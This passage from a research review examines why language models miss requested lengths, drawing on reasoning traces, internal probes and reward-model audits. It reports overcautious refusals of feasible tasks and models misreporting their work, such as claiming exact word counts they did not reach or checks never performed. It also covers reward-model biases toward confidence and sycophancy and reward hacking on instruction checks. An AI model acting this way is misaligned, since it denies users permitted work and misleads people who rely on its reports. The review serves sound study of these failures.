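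Some newer models also decline tasks, at least under a rule unrelated to length. Vasileva told models not to use a particular letter. In about 90 percent of their failed answers, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 declared the task infeasible, compared with fewer than 1 percent for open-weight models such as Llama. The marking program counted these refusals as failures because the explanations contained the banned letter, so the figures can't show whether the models would have failed if they had tried.

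### Counting in the reasoning

A reasoning model's working notes should provide a sound basis for a claim about length. Zhang and colleagues print three traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was expanding a very short story about a day at the beach. (The prompts printed beside two of the traces don't match them, apparently by mistake, but the targets are clear from the reasoning.)

| Target | Words of reasoning | Length stated in the reasoning | Words in the answer |
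| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 466 | "exactly 16 words" | 16 |
| 1,024 | 5,910 | "1024 words exactly" | 1,088 |
| 8,192 | 9,624 | "approximately 8200 words" | 8,961 |

For the 16-word version, the model wrote a sentence and numbered every word. Two of its next attempts had 15 words, which it reported before rewriting them. It measured length by actually counting the words, and its final claim was correct.

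When asked for 1,024 words, the model switched to counting sentence by sentence, and its counts were often wrong. It counted ten words in the nine-word opening sentence and 19 in a 23-word piece of dialogue. It trimmed the draft, decided the result was too short, added what it took to be 108 words, and reported a total of exactly 1,024. The last full draft seems to have had about 1,000 words. The answer had 1,088, so the model can't have copied that draft unchanged, and the text it counted was not the text it delivered.

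With the 8,192-word target, the model did not count its words. It planned a length for each section, such as 1,000 words for the introduction, and these lengths added up to about 8,200. It then wrote a draft of roughly 8,600 words and labeled it "approximately 8200 words", the planned total. The final answer was an even longer, different version of the story, in which a main character had a new name.

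Three traces are too few to show what the model usually does. The 16-word success is unrepresentative, because the same model missed exact 16-word targets by 131 percent on average across the benchmark. The traces do show that a model can appear to check its length and still report the requested number.

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) found similar behaviour in much newer models on a different task. They showed 205 models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas, and asked how many there were. In half of the measurements, the model had lost count by the time the row reached about 50 items, and the highest limit was 627. In 77 models that could run with or without reasoning, turning reasoning on multiplied token use by a median of 224 but left the median limit unchanged.

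Dai and Fan also examined 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer. In 434 of them, the final number could not be derived from the visible reasoning. In 57, the model named a number before it had counted anything, and every later "check" agreed with that number. In another 47, the model described checking without doing any. One model wrote that it had "performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count", but it showed no counting and answered 36 when there were 37 items. Visible reasoning isn't always a full record of what a model computes, and some companies show only a summary, but a reader can't treat such a statement as evidence that the model checked.

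These counting limits probably don't apply to prose. Identical items are hard to count because a model can't tie a note such as "that was number 40" to a particular item. Most words in a draft differ from their neighbours. Claude Sonnet 5 lost count of identical items at 89, but it could keep a running total through at least 320 separate additions and subtractions. A recent reasoning model could therefore probably count a 300-word draft accurately if it numbered every word. But it might not number them, or might deliver a different draft from the one it counted.

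### A promise, a prediction or a habit

The statement "Here is a 100-word summary" could be a report of the summary's length, a promise about it, or just a common way to begin a helpful reply. If 140 words follow, what went wrong depends on which of these it is. The studies above treat such statements as reports, which are either accurate or not.

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man has butter on his list but buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, whereas if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's list. The same distinction applies when a model says its summary will be 100 words and then writes 140. If the model was making a promise, its statement is like the shopper's list and it should have written a shorter summary, but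 if it was making a prediction, its statement is more like the detective's list and it should have said "140".

In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle argued that a promise places the speaker under an obligation, and that a sincere promise requires an intention to keep it. It is disputed whether a language model can intend anything, but researchers can test part of the idea without settling that. If an acknowledgement works like a promise, it should help to bring about the promised length, and a model that notices a mismatch should change the text rather than the promised length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did revise a draft that came to 15 words instead of 16, but it was working to the number in the user's request, and there is no sign that its own acceptance of that number made a difference.

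Dong and colleagues' results are mixed evidence for reading acknowledgements as predictions. The probes suggest that models have the information needed for a decent prediction, but the models' stated estimates had little relation to the lengths they wrote. Acknowledgements also don't look like predictions, because a model that usually runs over should often announce a higher number than the one it was given, and instead it repeats that number.

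One would expect that repetition if the opening is a habit. GLM-4-9B-Chat's word counts are the clearest example for length. Vasileva's banned-letter test provides another example, because some models used the forbidden letter when they restated the rule, and so broke it. This accounted for 52 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 288 failures on that rule and 46 of Claude Opus 4.7's 146.

The refusals at 8,192 words show that models open differently when the requested length is very large. If they accept requests out of habit, the habit doesn't cover every request. But o3-mini's refusals depended on whether the request said "equal to" or "at least", not on whether the model could write that much, so they may be just as conventional as the acceptances.

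*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers a way to combine the promise and habit readings. It describes a chat model as playing a character, usually a helpful assistant. Such a character would naturally promise a 100-word summary, and within the role that is a promise, even if nothing in the model has settled the length. The paper's example is twenty questions. A model can say that it has thought of an object without having chosen one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies.

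The same method would work for length. A researcher could stop a model just after "Here is a 100-word summary", have it continue from that point 50 times, and count the words in each version. If the lengths varied widely, the length was not yet settled when the model wrote the opening. If they clustered around 140 words, the length was already settled, but by something other than the number in the opening.

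The researcher could then leave the user's request at 100 words and change the model's opening to "Here is a 200-word summary", or delete it. If the summaries stayed the same length, the acknowledgement would have no effect, which would favour the habit reading. If they grew when the number did, the acknowledgement would work partly as a promise, though the model might be treating the edited opening as one more instruction. To test the prediction reading, the researcher would leave the opening unedited, use requests that the model nearly always overshoots, and check whether the number it announces ever moves towards the length it then writes.

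## Inside the network: what models represent about length

Dong and colleagues' probes suggest that a model's internal states contain more information about the length of its next answer than the model gives when asked. Later research measured how accurate that information is and traced how one model uses a requested length while writing a sentence.

### Probes and patching

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an internal state, a long list of numbers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each state contains 4,096 numbers. Components called attention heads copy information from the states of earlier tokens into those of later ones. Information never moves the other way, so nothing in the answer can affect the state at the last token of the user's request.

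A linear probe tests whether simple arithmetic can recover a quantity from these states. To build one for answer length, a researcher collects states and token counts as Dong and colleagues did, but fits only one weight for each number in the state instead of training a neural network. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to estimate the length. A weighted sum can't do much calculation of its own, so if the estimates are good on new prompts, the states probably already contained the information.

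A probe can find a feature that the model doesn't use for its task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work that showed this.

Activation patching tests more directly whether a model uses the length information it represents. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the requested length, then copies an internal state from one run into the same place in the other. If the model is told to write a 12-word sentence but stops after eight words when a state from an 8-word run is copied in, that state carried the length and later parts of the model used it.

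### Estimating how much is left to write

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B). One kind of probe estimates the total length of the answer from the last token of the prompt. Another estimates how many tokens remain at each token of the answer, using only the model's internal state and not the number of tokens written so far.

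An error of 40 tokens means little by itself, so Merzouk and colleagues compared the probes with simpler predictors. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, before the model has written anything:

| Basis for the estimate | Average error (tokens) |
| --- | --- |
| The same number for every answer | 58.7 |
| The length and vocabulary of the prompt | 50.5 |
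| The internal state at the end of the prompt | 42.3 |

The constant guess is the median length of the test answers, the best possible single guess. The probe beat it in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. But on GSM8K, predicting length from the wording of the problem alone gave half of the probe's advantage.

The answers averaged about 230 tokens, so the probe's error was a little under a fifth of the typical length. Much of that error is due to chance, because the same prompt can produce answers of different lengths. When Merzouk and colleagues drew ten answers to each problem, the lengths differed from the median for that problem by 30 to 35 tokens on average. No estimate based on the prompt alone could be much more accurate than that. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, encountered the same problem when predicting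 lengths to help servers group similar requests, and they also update their estimate at every token. At the start of an answer, a model's state reflects a typical length for that prompt, but the actual length is only partly determined.

The estimate improves as the model writes. On GSM8K, the probe for remaining length was off by 36.6 tokens on average, compared with 44.0 for a countdown that took the estimate from the end of the prompt and subtracted one for each token written, and 70.2 for a constant guess. The probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of the 20 combinations, so the states usually contain new information about length as the answer develops. As a check, Merzouk and colleagues trained identical probes on shuffled lengths, and these did hardly better than the constant guess.

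The estimate of remaining length can also rise. Qwen3-4B sometimes writes "Wait" after a mistake in its working and then starts to correct it. At the 55 places where this happened, the estimate rose by 73 tokens on average, while at comparable tokens elsewhere it fell by about one. Perhaps the state reflects the extra work to come. But "Wait" tends to come before long continuations, so the probe could have learned to raise its estimate whenever the word appears. The estimates were also inaccurate in these answers. In one example, the estimate jumped from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remained.

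Merzouk and colleagues tested each probe on datasets it had not been trained on, to see whether it had learned something general. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat a constant guess in 29 of 44 tests. Probes trained on two artificial tasks, counting up to or down from a given number, did so in only 2 of 28, and both successes were on the other counting task. These probes had probably learned to read the number in the prompt. The probes trained on ordinary questions had learned something closer to length in general, though they still failed a third of their tests.

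Merzouk and colleagues then tried to change the length of answers with the probe. Adding the probe's weights to a model's state raises the probe's estimate, and subtracting them lowers it. Doing this at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B changed the average length of GSM8K answers from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283, depending on how much was added or subtracted. The method worked less reliably at two earlier layers. A moderate addition at layer 8 shortened answers instead of lengthening them, and at layer 16 it made most answers run until the software cut them off.

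This kind of steering shows that the direction can affect length, but not that the model normally relies on it. Merzouk and colleagues did not test whether a push in a random direction would also change the length, or whether the steered answers were still correct.

A more important limitation for length instructions is that almost none of the prompts set a length, so the probes mostly estimate how long an answer will be when the model is free to choose. The two counting tasks do set a length, and for counting down, Llama's average error was only 5 tokens, compared with 150 for a constant guess. But there the number in the prompt determines exactly what the model has to write, which is not true of a 100-word summary.

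Merzouk and colleagues did not test whether adding "in 100 words" to a prompt changes the probe's estimate of response length. If the probe estimated nearly 190 tokens after such a request, the model would have been heading for about 140 words before it wrote "Sure!" An estimate of about 133 tokens, or 100 words, followed by a 140-word answer would instead suggest that the model departed from the target while writing.

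A different kind of model provides a little evidence that an early length estimate can respond to an instruction. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises all of them over several steps, filling any unused positions at the end with padding. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked it to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one step, it gave padding a probability close to 1 at every position beyond 55, although most of the words were still undecided. The final answer had 50 tokens. When they varied the number of sentences requested, the estimate after the first step closely tracked the final length. However, they tested only one question, and a number of sentences is an easier target than a number of words.

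### Counting down to a requested length

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, studied prompts that do set a length. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'." For targets below 11 words, nearly all the sentences had exactly the right length. Errors grew slowly for longer targets, and at 24 words the median error was still under four words.

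They used patching to find where the model keeps the target. The experiment is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose the model answers an 8-word request with "She looked at the stars through a telescope" and a 12-word request with "She looked at the stars through a very old and dusty telescope". The first seven words are the same, so the requested length decides what comes eighth. The experiment then goes like this:

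1. Run the model on the 8-word request and save the internal state at the token "-word", after a chosen layer.
2. Give the model the 12-word request, followed by "She looked at the stars through a".
3. When the model reaches the chosen layer, replace its state at "-word" with the saved one.
4. Measure how strongly the model now favours "telescope" as the next word.

The token "-word" is identical in both requests, so swapping its state can only have an effect if the model has already copied the target length into it from the preceding number.

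Dunefsky and colleagues repeated this at every layer, for many pairs of requests. From about layer 4, the swap made the model much more likely to end the sentence at the shorter length, but after layer 18 it had almost no effect. So the model copies the target length into "-word" in the early layers, and by layer 18 it has already passed that information to later tokens.

Dunefsky and colleagues next looked for the attention heads that do the copying at layer 18. As the model wrote its sentence, only three heads drew noticeably on the "-word" token. One was most active fairly early in the sentence, another became active around the middle, and the third peaked just before the end. Their combined output rose smoothly and was highest right before the target length, so the researchers call them countdown heads. They identified the heads by the size of their outputs, which is weaker evidence than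 showing that switching the heads off disrupts sentence length.

An attention head computes a "query" from the current token and a "key" from each earlier token, and copies most from the tokens whose keys best match the query. In the countdown heads, the key encodes the target length and the query encodes the current position. As the position approaches the target, the match improves and the head copies more, so the model can detect that the end is near without subtracting one number from another.

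The same heads also work with lengths that the prompt doesn't state. Dunefsky and colleagues wrote prompts containing two random strings of equal length and then began a third. The model predicted that the third would end at about the same length. When the researchers replaced the states at the closing marks of the first two strings with states from a prompt with shorter strings, the predicted end moved to match the shorter length.

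They also searched ordinary text and chat logs for places where the countdown heads had strong output. These included the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, the ends of cells in text tables, and the lines of haikus. In one chat, an assistant was writing out a series of coin tosses. The user had not specified how many, but the assistant had given a number in its reply.

If the countdown heads can use a number from the assistant's reply, as this last case suggests, then an acknowledgement such as "Here is a 100-word summary" might help to set the summary's length. But this is only one example, which Dunefsky and colleagues picked by hand, and they didn't change the number to see whether the signal changed too.

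### The same mechanism in line breaks

The geometry of the countdown heads matches an earlier finding in a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how it continues prose wrapped to a fixed maximum line width, using widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the line breaks in the right places with high probability.

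To decide where to break a line, the model has to estimate how many characters are already on it, because it receives tokens rather than characters. It also has to infer the maximum width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word will fit. In one example, the next word was "aluminum", which needed ten characters including the space before it and the full stop.

Several attention heads together estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Roughly speaking, they multiply the number of tokens since the break by an average token length of about four characters, then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. When Gurnee and colleagues read the count with probes, the typical error was about five characters.

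The model's internal states for different character counts lie along a curve that twists through about six dimensions, so neighbouring counts are similar but distinguishable. A single number that grew with each character would need either enormous values or very small differences between neighbouring counts. The widths of earlier lines lie along a similar curve. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that rotate one curve onto the other so that the two match best when the line is nearly full. Each head responds most strongly at a slightly different distance from the edge, so together they estimate that distance much more precisely than one head could.

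Gurnee and colleagues also showed that the model uses this information. Removing the part of the state that holds the character count seriously damaged only the model's predictions of line breaks. Substituting a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

Dunefsky and colleagues found the same arrangement in Llama, with one curve for the target, another for the position, and a few heads that compare them with different offsets. Two companies built these models separately, so the arrangement may be a common solution, but the two studies are not fully independent because Gurnee and Ameisen worked on both. The curve also may not be universal. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for it in Gemma-2 and Qwen3 models on four other tasks, such as tracking indentation or the depth of nested brackets. They found it when the model could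 work out the quantity from the current token alone, but the results were messier when the model had to combine information from several positions.

### From one sentence to a hundred words

These results show that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, released in 2024, has a working internal mechanism for comparing its position with a target, and uses it to write sentences of exactly the right length. "Models can't count" is therefore too strong an explanation for missed lengths.

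Even so, much newer models hit targets of 5 to 12 words only about half the time in tests by Zhan and colleagues. The results probably differ because the tasks allow different amounts of freedom. Any sentence that ends in "telescope" will do, so the model can add or drop an adjective to reach the right word count. A factual answer such as "The capital of France is Paris" leaves much less room for such changes.

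The countdown has only been shown on short targets. Dunefsky and colleagues give results for sentences of up to 24 words, and the widest lines in the Claude study hold roughly 25 words. Accuracy was already falling within that range, from almost no error at targets below 11 words to an error of nearly four words, or about 16 percent, at a target of 24. LIFEBench also found errors that grow faster than the target in much longer texts, although nobody has shown that the same heads are responsible.

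A 100-word summary also poses a different problem from the sentence task, where the model needs the countdown to time one particular word. To finish a summary of several sentences at the right length, the model has to start choosing shorter sentences or fewer points well before the end. A signal that is strongest in the last few words comes too late for that. The model would need to relate the words remaining to the content remaining, and none of these experiments tested whether it does. Work by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it. They measured how much information a model's states share with the text it writes next, and found that the states carried information about distant text only when the task required it. On text with mainly local structure, most of the shared information concerned the next token or so.

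A model can also track the length of a long text without acting on it, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's evenly spaced markers suggested. Such a model needs a stronger connection between the count and the decision to stop more than it needs a better counter.

### Signs that a model will break an instruction

In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained probes on models' internal states to predict, before the first token of the answer, whether a model would comply with several kinds of instruction. If those states showed in advance that a model was about to miss a requested length, replying "Sure!" would be a worse error than a bad guess, because the model would have contained the information needed to hedge.

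The probes worked fairly well on new tasks with familiar kinds of instruction, scoring between 0.74 and 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On kinds of instruction missing from their training data, they did little better than chance. Shifting the model's internal states toward "will comply" improved compliance slightly. That direction was related mainly to how the prompt was phrased, which fits Zhan and colleagues' finding that rewording a length instruction can greatly change how often models follow it.

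The study's five main kinds of instruction didn't include length limits. The probes didn't carry over to new kinds of instruction, so we can't assume they would work for length limits.

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, did include length among their nine tasks, with sentences of 2 to 21 words and texts of 30 to 280 characters. Other tasks covered requirements such as topic, tone and JSON format. They trained a separate probe for each task and a general one for all nine. The general probe did worse than most of the specialised ones, and probes for one task usually transferred poorly to others. Like the results from Heo and colleagues, this suggests that models have no single internal signal that they are following an instruction. If so, a model that opens with "Sure!" is not basing that reply on a general signal of compliance, though it may have signals for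 particular kinds of instruction.

Rocchetti and Ferrara also conclude that models don't plan compliance in advance, because their probes performed at chance until the answer began. Their design can't support this conclusion. Their examples of failure were correct answers to one request attached to a different request, such as a 20-word sentence after a request for 5 words, rather than answers in which the model itself had broken the instruction. The model processed the request and the attached text in a single pass, in which later text can't affect the model's state at earlier positions. Its state at the end of the request was therefore the same whether the text that followed was right or wrong, and a probe of that state would perform at chance even if the model planned every answer in detail.

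The results for text already in progress don't have this problem. Probe accuracy rose to between 85 and 95 percent once the answer began, with a further peak at the end-of-sequence token. So a model's states can reflect whether a text fits the request, including its length. A model would need this information to write an accurate "(100 words)" at the end of a summary. But many of the mismatches were large, and telling 20 words from 5 is much easier than telling 140 from 100.

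Later work suggests some caution about high scores from probes of this kind. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) looks at prompts containing two conflicting instructions, such as a developer's request for thorough answers and a user's request for answers under 50 words. A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted which instruction the model would follow, with a peak score of 0.97, but a predictor that used only surface features of the prompt came within 17 points of that. The paper also notes that a high score is to be expected, since a model that sometimes does one thing and sometimes another must represent the difference somewhere. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses a model's internal states from before the answer to predict whether it will succeed at a task, and also compares this predictor with one that uses only the prompt's word count.

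Missed lengths may be especially hard to detect in advance, because a summary that is 40 words too long usually reads just like one of the right length, even though counting the words would reveal the error. In *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, Heo et al. (2025) tested ways of estimating how likely a model is to have followed an instruction. Existing methods struggled most with subtle errors. Using internal states helped somewhat but was still inadequate in complex cases.

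## Audits of reward models: whether training favours long answers and ready agreement

Preference training could make a language model miss a length it is able to hit. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers that break length instructions, the language model learns to break such instructions, even if it can count well. Researchers audit reward models for this by comparing the scores of paired answers that differ in one respect, such as length.

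### How comparisons become scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It converts two scores into the probability that a person would choose one answer over the other:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, r(x, A) is the reward model's score for answer A, and exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 0.5 gives 62 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent.

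Training adjusts the reward model until the answers people chose get high probabilities. If people choose the longer answer more often than the shorter one, giving long answers higher scores is an easy way to fit their choices, even though the formula has no term for length.

### How training amplifies a small difference

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of training a language model on these scores:

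π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β)

- π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model responds to prompt x with answer y.
- π\*(y | x) is the probability that the ideally trained model does so.
- R(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer.
- β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A small β lets training change the model a lot.
- ∝ means "is proportional to". To get actual probabilities, one divides each product by the total for all possible answers.

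In an invented example, a user asks for at most 50 words, and the two candidate answers are 45 and 120 words long. The starting model is 20 times as likely to write the short one. The reward model scores the long one 0.5 higher, perhaps because it has more detail, and β is 0.1. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the long answer by exp(0.5 / 0.1), or about 148. The odds shift from 20 to 1 in favour of the short answer to about 7 to 1 in favour of the long one.

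By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.5 means 62 percent of people would choose the long answer, but the trained model would give it 88 percent of the time. A mild preference among raters can therefore make a model that nearly always followed length instructions usually fail to follow them.

The numbers are only illustrative, because real training does not fully reach the ideal result and reward models use different scales. Direct preference optimization is designed to reach the same result, so it can also amplify small preferences.

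### Early evidence that longer answers score higher

Researchers documented length bias soon after chat assistants became popular. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), Shen and colleagues scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on human comparisons from Anthropic, and longer answers tended to score higher. Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that much of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning came from making answers longer, according to the review in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024). Park and colleagues reported in 2024 that direct preference optimization had the same problem.

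Repeated training can strengthen the bias toward long answers. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes a method in which a language model judges its own new answers, and those judgments become the next round of training data. Without a correction for length, the preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Training on such pairs teaches the model to write longer answers, which it then judges in the next round.

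Human comparisons favour longer answers only mildly. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that people chose the longer answer in 59.8 percent of its test pairs. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports 58 percent for the Anthropic comparisons it used. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also describes the length bias in human preferences as consistent but modest.

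The reward models were more biased toward long answers than the people were. Zhao and colleagues trained one on the Anthropic data, starting from the language model Qwen2.5-7B. It agreed with the human choice 81 percent of the time when people had chosen the longer answer, but only 57 percent of the time when they had chosen the shorter one. For a reward model based on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 81 and 48 percent, so it did slightly worse than chance when people had chosen the shorter answer.

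A reward model's bias towards long answers carries over into the language model trained with it. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, trained a language model with an ordinary reward model, and its answers became about a third longer. When they used reward models with less length bias, the answers ranged from about a third shorter than the original model's to 15 percent longer. When Cai and colleagues replaced an ordinary reward model with their corrected version, the trained model's answers were less than half as long. Since only the reward model changed, these results are good evidence that reward models can cause long answers.

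But Bu and colleagues also note that in their preliminary experiments, the problem did not appear with every model and dataset.

### Length as a sign of information

A preference for longer answers can be reasonable, because longer answers often contain more of what a reader wants. Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, studied language models that act as judges. They split an answer's chance of winning a comparison into two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, and it does depend on length. Their experiments suggest that length affects the judges' verdicts mainly through information mass.

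How much information people want depends on the question. Bu and colleagues say that users who write "Explain to me like I'm five" usually want a fuller answer, while a direct answer is better for a question about what gives garlic its spice. Standard corrections for length bias ignore this difference. When Bu and colleagues tested two such corrections, errors fell from 64 percent to less than 40 on pairs where length shouldn't have counted, but rose from 19 percent to about 45 on the remaining pairs, and overall accuracy fell.

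How much information an answer should include depends on the request, and a length instruction is an extreme case. Someone who asks for a 100-word summary has said they don't want another 40 words of information. If a reward model has learned from ordinary questions that more information is better, it will tend to score a 140-word summary higher unless it has also learned to account for the instruction.

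The benefit of extra length also levels off. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to their reward model's scores, which rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that, the curve was much flatter and sometimes fell slightly. A 100-word summary is about 133 tokens long, so this reward model would give little or no bonus for writing 140 words instead. The turning point probably varies, because many answers in their data are short, but the result shows that a length bias doesn't have to favour ever longer answers.

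### Newer reward models can penalise long answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether length bias persists in five reward models that anyone can download. One is an older OpenAssistant model based on DeBERTa, a small language model. The other four are newer, and one of them, Skywork-Llama-8B, led a major ranking of reward models at the time.

The audit used grade-school maths problems, since a correct solution stays correct when it is padded out. Each problem had a concise correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect solution of similar length (184 words) and a verbose version of the correct one (477 words). The audit measured how often each reward model scored the concise and verbose correct solutions above the incorrect one. Without length bias, the result should be the same for both.

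| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The older model's scores didn't separate correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but they strongly favoured long solutions. The newer models were much better at scoring correct solutions higher, but they favoured short ones. Fein and colleagues attribute this bias towards short solutions to the newer models' training data, which developers had selected to remove the preference for verbosity. The selection seems to have overcorrected, because AllenAI-Llama-8B often scored a wrong solution above a correct but wordy one.

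A language model wrote the verbose solutions, and a 477-word solution to a simple problem may be worse in ways other than length. The penalty also may not extend to other kinds of request. On a broad collection of prompts and answers, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores still rose somewhat with length (a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model). That figure mixes answers to different prompts, whereas training depends on comparing the scores of answers to the same prompt. When Fein and colleagues generated 64 answers to each of several hundred ordinary requests, the correlation between length and score within a request had an average magnitude of only 0.10 across the five models.

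The claim that reward models favour long answers was a fair summary in 2023 but is too simple now. The leading AI companies don't publish their reward models, so outsiders can't tell which bias, if any, shaped the best-known assistants.

### Reward models that see a length instruction

Fein and colleagues' maths problems included no length instructions, so a 477-word solution didn't break any. Bu and colleagues didn't test explicit length instructions either. To learn whether a reward model would penalise a 140-word answer to a request for 100 words, researchers have to include that request in the prompt.

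Cai and colleagues did this with six reward models that they trained from Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. To check how much the prompt mattered, they first replaced each prompt with the words "empty prompt" or with a prompt from another conversation, and compared the reward models' choices with the original human ones. For the model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 57.9 percent with the right prompts, 58.2 percent with empty ones and 56.3 percent with unrelated ones. Across the six models, at least 85 percent of the choices stayed the same when the prompt changed.

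A reward model that mostly ignores the prompt can't reward compliance with an instruction in it. Cai and colleagues confirmed this directly by building pairs in which both answers dealt with the request but only one met the length limit. All the reward models chose the compliant answer about half the time, no better than chance.

That result doesn't show whether the reward models ignored length or consistently preferred longer answers, though in either case they would not have been scoring compliance. A model that always chose the longer answer would also score 50 percent on a test with equal numbers of upper and lower limits.

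These reward models were weak, however. None matched human choices more than 64 percent of the time, and a rule that always picked the longer answer would have matched them almost 60 percent of the time.

In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger reward models on instructions in general. They collected 842 sets of instructions with an average of five requirements each, including numerical ones, and had people or programs check whether each answer met every requirement. All the answers to a given prompt came from the same language model, which kept differences in style small. The reward models ranked the answers, and Wen and colleagues scored the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

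The best of the eight reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored 0.133. If no scores are tied, it put the better answer first in about 57 percent of pairs. Gemini 3 Flash, a general language model that Wen and colleagues used as a judge, scored 0.513. So a reward model can be among the best at recognising good answers but poor at recognising which answer followed the instructions. Wen and colleagues don't report separate length results for these reward models, and nobody seems to have published a test of today's best reward models on length instructions alone.

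The cause is probably a lack of suitable training examples. When Cai and colleagues trained reward models directly on comparisons with length limits, the models quickly learned to choose the compliant answer but became worse at judging quality. Language models trained on checkable rules can fail similarly. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes responses that satisfy every constraint without answering the request.

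Removing a reward model's length bias isn't enough to teach a language model to follow instructions. Zhao and colleagues trained language models with their original and corrected reward models, then tested them on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions. The correction cut the Qwen model's average answer from 254 tokens to 174, but the share of prompts on which the model followed all the instructions rose only from 17.4 to 19.0 percent. For the Gemma model, that share rose from 18.0 to 19.6 percent. This evidence is indirect because IFEval covers many rules besides length, but it is what one would expect if the correction shortens answers in general without making their length depend on the instruction.

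### Confidence, agreement and "Sure!"

Length bias in reward models could explain why a language model asked for a 100-word summary writes 140 words, but not why it introduces the result with "Here is a 100-word summary". Explaining that introduction requires knowing whether reward models also favour confident and agreeable wording.

Fein and colleagues found strong evidence that reward models favour confident answers. They took answers to questions from four collections and measured how often the models scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, with and without an added opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The hedge reduced accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The reduction was 9.4 points for the old DeBERTa model and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the four newer ones. The newer models therefore had the larger bias towards confidence, although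 they no longer rewarded verbosity in the maths test.

Hedging usually didn't raise the score of a wrong answer either. On multiple-choice maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the confident version only 0.7 percent of the time. A language model trained with such a reward model would learn to sound sure whether or not it was right.

Fein and colleagues also tested for sycophancy. They took questions that each reward model had judged correctly and added a suggested answer to the user's message. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of cases in which the reward model favoured the answer that agreed with it ranged from 24 percent for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63 percent for the DeBERTa model. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored 58 percent, even though it is one of the newer models. These results suggest how preference training could have increased sycophantic agreement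 in the open model OLMo-3-7B.

Fein and colleagues found directions in the reward models' internal states that distinguished long answers from short ones and hedged answers from unhedged ones. Removing these directions greatly reduced most of the biases. The bias towards agreement was harder to remove, because the same approach also made the reward models less likely to agree with users who were right.

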